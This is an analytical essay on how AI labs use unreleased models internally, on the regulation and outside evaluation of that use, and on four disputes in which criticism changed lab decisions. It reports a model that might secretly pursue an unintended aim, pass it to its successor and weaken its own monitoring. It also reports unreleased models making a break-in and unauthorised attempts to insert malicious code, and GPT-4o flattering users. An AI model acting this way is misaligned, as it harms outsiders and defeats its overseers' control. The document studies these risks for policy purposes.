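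In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the advantage to grow. If AI doubles the speed of research, a three-month gap between internal and public models will cover what used to be six months of progress. Releasing a model also takes work, such as building safeguards and preparing products, which a lab racing to build the next model may prefer to skip.

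Patel also objects on safety grounds. He argues that if a lab does not trust a model with the public, it should not trust the model to build its successor. He compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby. He proposes barring labs from using a model to develop the next one until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. The public version could have extra safeguards and even refuse to help with AI research, although Anthropic drew complaints for restricting other people's research while continuing its own.

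His argument is persuasive if the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, which most worried the employees in Mills's account. It is weaker if the danger is misuse. A model might reliably do what its developers intend and still be easy for a terrorist to trick, in which case it would be safer with trusted staff than with the public. Patel's rule would also give a lab a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because the lab would have to wait until 90 days after release to start using the model for research.

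A lab that withholds a model should say which danger it has in mind. Keeping the model inside the company is a sensible precaution against misuse, but a lab that fears it cannot control the model should also stop its own staff from using it for sensitive research.

### Risks from the lab's own use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, examines how labs use their models internally. Labs had already experimented with "helpful-only" models, which obey even harmful requests. Internal models might also have permissions that no customer would get, such as access to the company's code, its computing clusters or the weights of their own successors.

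Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is that the company loses control of a model that secretly pursues an aim its developers did not intend. If researchers used such a model to write training code and prepare data, it could pass the aim on to its successor or weaken the monitoring meant to detect it. The successor might then do more of the research with fewer people checking its work.

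The other danger is that a few people inside a company gain enormous power before anyone else notices. Governments and the public mostly judge progress by the models they can see. If only a company's leaders could use its best model, hardly anyone would be able to object to how they used it.

Much of this was speculation in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because labs said little about internal use. There is now some evidence that labs have been careless with their own models. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's August risk report also described unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. At OpenAI, unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

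This evidence shows that a model can have weaker safeguards inside a company than outside, and that it can harm outsiders before its release. It doesn't show that a model has secretly shaped its successor. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

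### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers risks throughout a model's life. The table draws on a comparison in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

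| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators get on internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter | Confidential summaries every quarter | Mainly the developer's general safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the developer never releases the model |
| Full report on a particular model | Public, but only on release | Public, but only on release | For regulators, when the model goes on the market |

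Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees in safety roles who report concerns, while the RAISE Act has no such provision.

These laws give developers a lot of discretion. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear whether ten researchers using a model all day to write training code would count. The quarterly reports are summaries, not test results, and regulators have no independent way to check them. Maheshwari and colleagues add that the state laws require companies to follow their own safety plans but set no minimum standard for those plans.

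Internal models also change more often than public ones. A company could assess a model in January, then give it new training and tools every day in February. If the company considered each change too small to report, regulators wouldn't learn about any of them until the next quarterly summary.

European law is less clear about models that never go on sale. Kwon and Casper think a company that builds a model into its own working systems may legally count as having put it on the market, but nobody has tested this interpretation. If it is wrong, regulators could know the company's general policy and hear about accidents but not learn what the model can do.

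Anthropic had not released Model 2, so SB 53 did not require a public report on it. Anthropic still discussed the model in a 186-page public risk report.

### Outside checks before public release

Amodei had already called for compulsory tests before release. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would start outside checks much earlier and also cover internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.

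Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic said it would try 14 days voluntarily. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the idea but wants a longer wait. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the proposed period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, while Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These forecasts are uncertain, but the wait would also give testers time to find problems before a model is used to improve its successor.

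Deciding when to test is difficult because staff may move gradually from trying a model out to relying on it, and one test provides little information about a model that keeps changing. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, including attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

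System cards for unreleased models would be easier to introduce. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write one before using a model internally and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose, among other things, how long a model works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest updating the test scores after each major change and at least every 90 days.

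Publishing all of this could help competitors or help attackers evade the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted reviewers. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it redacted parts of a risk report but let METR read the full text and comment on the redactions.

A card still depends on what the company chooses to write. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points out that Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's reports in September, when he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside review can expose weak evidence behind a confident conclusion. Anthropic judged in February that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement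 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Evaluators who work inside the company can check more than a system card or a single test covers. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have also found ways past unreleased safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. Evaluators inside the company could also look at how employees use a model, including any weaker versions that the public card might not mention.

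Embedding outside evaluators in the company is the most promising compromise because it keeps dangerous models away from the public without leaving the company to judge itself. It does little for an outside scientist who wants to use the model, and government evaluators may have political or military interests of their own. Evaluators also need the right to stay when their findings are unwelcome. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

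## When has criticism changed a lab's decision?

Anthropic gave outside evaluators access before any law required it, but this does not show that critics persuaded it to. Companies change their plans for many reasons, and people who complained beforehand tend to claim credit.

To judge whether criticism changed a lab's decision, we need to know what the lab decided, who objected, how soon the lab responded, what it conceded, what it kept, and what else could explain the change. The lab may have already planned the change, or a competitor or a court may have forced it. A quick response makes these explanations less likely, since less can happen in two days than in six months. Readers can easily miss what the lab kept, because companies announce their concessions but rarely list what they refused.

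### AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024 the journal Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind had let anyone download the previous version, and biologists had built many tools on it. It offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website for non-commercial use, with a limit of ten predictions a day. The website could not handle new drug-like molecules, although one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how these behave.

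Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature, asked repeatedly for the code and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine others then complained to the journal in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues) that other scientists could not check the results or use the model on a large scale. DeepMind had supplied pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but they expected that turning this into working software would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a journal endorsing a company's results when nobody could reproduce them.

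More than 650 scientists had endorsed the letter by 16 May. By then the developers had promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They also raised the website's daily limit to 20. Isomorphic Labs announced the release of the code and weights on 11 November.

Anyone may download the released code for non-commercial use, but scientists have to apply for the weights. Under the terms of its *AlphaFold 3* request form, Google grants access "at Google's sole discretion", and recipients may use only weights that come directly from Google. The terms still excluded drug companies. Isomorphic uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for itself and with pharmaceutical partners, so these terms protected its business.

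Safety does not explain the original restrictions well. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, mentioned biosecurity as one reason a journal might accept a paper without code, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind had never given this reason itself. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, John Jumper, a lead developer of the model, said the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. DeepMind could therefore release the weights without contradicting any warning of its own.

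Criticism probably caused DeepMind's promise to release AlphaFold 3, or at least brought it forward. DeepMind may have intended to publish the model eventually, since its researchers described themselves as already "working on" the release. Competition is a less likely cause, because DeepMind made the promise within eight days of the paper, before anyone had reproduced the model. But competition did give DeepMind a further reason to keep the promise, since the startup Chai Discovery released a similar model in September and Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had begun to reproduce AlphaFold 3.

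### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing them. On 3 April a Google manager told TechCrunch that the company had published no card because it considered the release experimental, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

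Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google had released its best model before finishing its tests. Google replied that it had not broken its commitments and would publish a fuller report later.

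The card is weak evidence that criticism worked. Google had described it as "forthcoming" on 2 April, according to Fortune (2025), so the company had probably planned to publish it anyway. A change on 28 April is stronger evidence. Critics had complained that the card did not mention outside testing, and Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

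On 29 August, PauseAI published a letter from 60 British legislators, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. They called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name all outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

Google answered that it was meeting its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google also said the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered direct questions about this in April, so the legislators did get the name of one tester, but not the other names, the dates or a timetable. Google could argue that the Seoul promise to report publicly had set no deadline.

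Google's later record is mixed. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card contained more information than earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, was still disappointed that Google had not named the outside testers. In February 2026 Google upgraded its Deep Think system without publishing any safety results. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google argued that its own rules did not require them, then said it had done extra tests and would share them soon.

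Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and included a section on independent testing. The report is a great improvement on the earlier six pages, but California and the European Union had begun to require safety documents by then, so the law may explain the improvement better than the letter does.

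### GPT-4o comes back, then goes

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. It wanted ChatGPT to choose the right mode for each question so that people would not have to pick a model from a list. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

Users protested on Reddit and X. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others thought of it as a friend and found GPT-5 cold. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Within a week OpenAI had restored it for all paying users, but not for free users. Altman also promised plenty of notice before OpenAI removed it again.

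Criticism is almost certainly the main reason OpenAI reversed its day-old decision to withdraw GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued the model. A fault in the system that switched between GPT-5's modes had also made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. That gave OpenAI another reason to offer GPT-4o again, but it does not explain why the company kept it for another six months.

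OpenAI also faced pressure to withdraw GPT-4o. In April the company had been forced to undo an update because the model was flattering users. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. Other families sued later.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Two weeks may not have been the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though with hundreds of millions of users that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Low use and the lawsuits are both plausible reasons, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

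If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its fans could have kept the model, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn it from a vulnerable teenager.

### Fable's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Users were notified when they triggered Fable's filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. But Anthropic disclosed in the card that Fable would also give users weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, such as how to spread training across many chips, without telling them.

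Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original description of these limits. Anthropic could quietly modify the user's request, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or fine-tune a small number of weights to make the model less useful for this work. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

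Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, found it "appalling" to be secretly denied access to the best models for his work, and called Anthropic "anti-science". He asked on Interconnects why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it did for biology. Without one, he could not trust the model in his field.

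Dean Ball, a former White House adviser then at a think tank, called the hidden limits "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. He also thought they greatly strengthened the argument that labs exaggerate danger to justify a monopoly. The criticism was a serious warning for Anthropic because some of the critics usually agreed with the company about safety.

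Jeremy Howard of fast.ai had a different objection, which a visible notice would not answer. He argued that Anthropic was letting its own staff use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the company would gain power over its rivals. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he instead proposed that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and that everyone else should have access.

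Anthropic mainly argued that Fable might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the people it worried about most were the least likely to obey. It later added that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Commercial interest probably played a part too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading.

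Anthropic also gave a technical reason for secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a filter notifies users, they can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. A visible filter therefore has to be harder to evade, which takes time to build, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. A hidden filter can be narrower and interrupt fewer innocent users.

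By 10 June Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and on 11 June it revised the system card. Fable would now pass flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user, while developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason. Criticism clearly caused this change, because Anthropic had defended the hidden limits in a document published only a day earlier, and no competitor or government had given it another reason to reverse.

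The restriction stayed, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might interrupt more harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argued that the visible version was still better. The hidden version might have affected only three requests in 10,000, but a researcher who got a strange answer could never know whether the restriction had caused it. He would accept ten times as many interruptions if people could see them.

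Other critics wanted more from Anthropic. DeepLearning.AI argued that customers should be able to use a product for any legitimate purpose, and compared Anthropic's rule to Microsoft banning people from using Windows to write competing software. Lambert praised the quick change but said it had not fully restored trust. Howard did not get what he wanted either, and there is no evidence that his objection led to the 14-day wait on internal research use that Anthropic announced in November.

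### Are weights harder to win than documents?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their critics documents, extra time and a visible notice, but no weights or training data. Similarly, Meta withdrew the Galactica demo within three days but left the weights online.

AlphaFold 3 is a clear exception, because the scientists asked for the weights and got them, though only for approved academic use. Labs also refuse to publish documents. Kahn and Nolan reported that in April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. Several large companies put off publishing summaries of their training data until the European Union could fine them.

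How much a lab would lose by giving in explains these cases better than whether the critics want documents or weights. DeepMind gave up fairly little by releasing AlphaFold 3's weights, because the licence still kept out drug companies that might compete with Isomorphic. A list of training sources could help authors win a very expensive lawsuit, even though it is only a document. It is especially hard to get a company to release the weights of a new frontier model, because it earns money from them and cannot take them back.

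If cost explains these decisions, labs should be more willing to release weights when a model is old or specialised, or when the licence protects their business. Competition from DeepSeek explains OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models better than criticism does, though the release may seem to fit this pattern because the company kept its best models closed.

### The disputes that nobody remembers

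Any lesson from four well-known disputes may be misleading. Suppose critics make 100 demands and labs grant ten. If journalists cover nine of the ten successes but only 18 of the 90 failures, the public will hear about 27 disputes, and critics will seem to win a third of the time instead of a tenth.

The public record also leaves out some successes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable because of Anthropic's 30-day data rule, which Anthropic later relaxed for some customers. Large customers can often negotiate such changes in private, and a lab that expects a bad reaction may drop a plan before announcing it.

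Critics also have to know what a lab is doing. They learned of Fable's hidden limits because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company that kept quiet about similar limits might have avoided the dispute. If labs conclude that disclosure leads to disputes, successful criticism could make them less open.

A better study would start with a complete list of demands, including the ones labs ignored. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest, because its researchers ask every company the same questions, whether or not there has been a scandal. The drop in cooperation after 2024 suggests that public ranking may lose its effect once companies are willing to refuse. But the index measures disclosure, so it cannot show how labs respond to demands for weights or hosted access.

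### Why did some critics succeed?

Customers got the fastest results. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave way to their users in about a day, while legislators and policy experts spent months pressing Google for details. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. The biologists who wanted AlphaFold 3 were not paying customers, but their disapproval mattered to DeepMind because it wanted scientists to respect its work and had published in Nature partly to earn that respect.

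Criticism also worked better when critics agreed with each other. More than 1,000 scientists had endorsed the AlphaFold letter's specific complaint by the end of May. Fable's hidden limits angered both supporters of open models and people who usually sided with Anthropic on safety. Hardly anyone defended the secrecy, so Anthropic could end it without upsetting another group of critics.

Critics find it much harder to agree on access to model weights, so a lab can cite one group's objections as a reason to refuse the other. GPT-4o users who wanted to keep the model faced a similar problem once families began to sue, because OpenAI could no longer keep it without ignoring people who thought it was dangerous.

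A demand is easier to meet when it requires little of a company, though companies may exaggerate the burden of changes they do not want to make. Anthropic already had a system for passing requests from Fable to Opus, so it could extend this to AI research within days. Howard was asking Anthropic to stop using its own best model for frontier research, which would have been a much greater sacrifice. The British legislators' demand is harder to explain this way, because Google could have named its testers with almost no direct effort. It may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent, or may have had confidentiality agreements with them.

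Customers have more influence if they can take their business elsewhere. People who disliked losing GPT-4o could cancel their subscriptions and try Claude or Gemini, and AI researchers could switch to OpenAI or open models. The British legislators could not make a comparable threat, since Gemini's users were unlikely to leave over a late safety report. But critics can succeed without an alternative, as the AlphaFold scientists did when they won their promise before they had an equivalent model.

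Four cases are too few to show which of these advantages matters most, especially because paying customers can usually switch to a rival too. The table shows the method applied to each case.

| Decision | Critics | Time to respond | Conceded | Kept | Rival explanation | Likely effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 published without code, May 2024 | More than 1,000 scientists | Promise within 8 days; release after 6 months | Code, and weights for approved academics | Ban on commercial use; power to refuse applicants | Release already planned; competing models | Strong on the promise, weaker on the terms |
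| Gemini 2.5 Pro released without a system card, March 2025 | Policy experts, PauseAI and 60 British legislators | Card after 22 days; reply to the letter the same day | Mention of outside testing; later, one tester's name | Other testers' names, test dates and a timetable | Card already planned; later, new laws | Small |
| GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | 1 day | Six more months for paying users; promise of notice | No return for free users; power to retire the model | Faulty launch of GPT-5 | Strong but temporary |
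| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, June 2026 | AI researchers and developers | Apology after about 1 day; revised card after 2 | Visible notice | The restriction itself | None with much support | Strong on visibility, none on the restriction |
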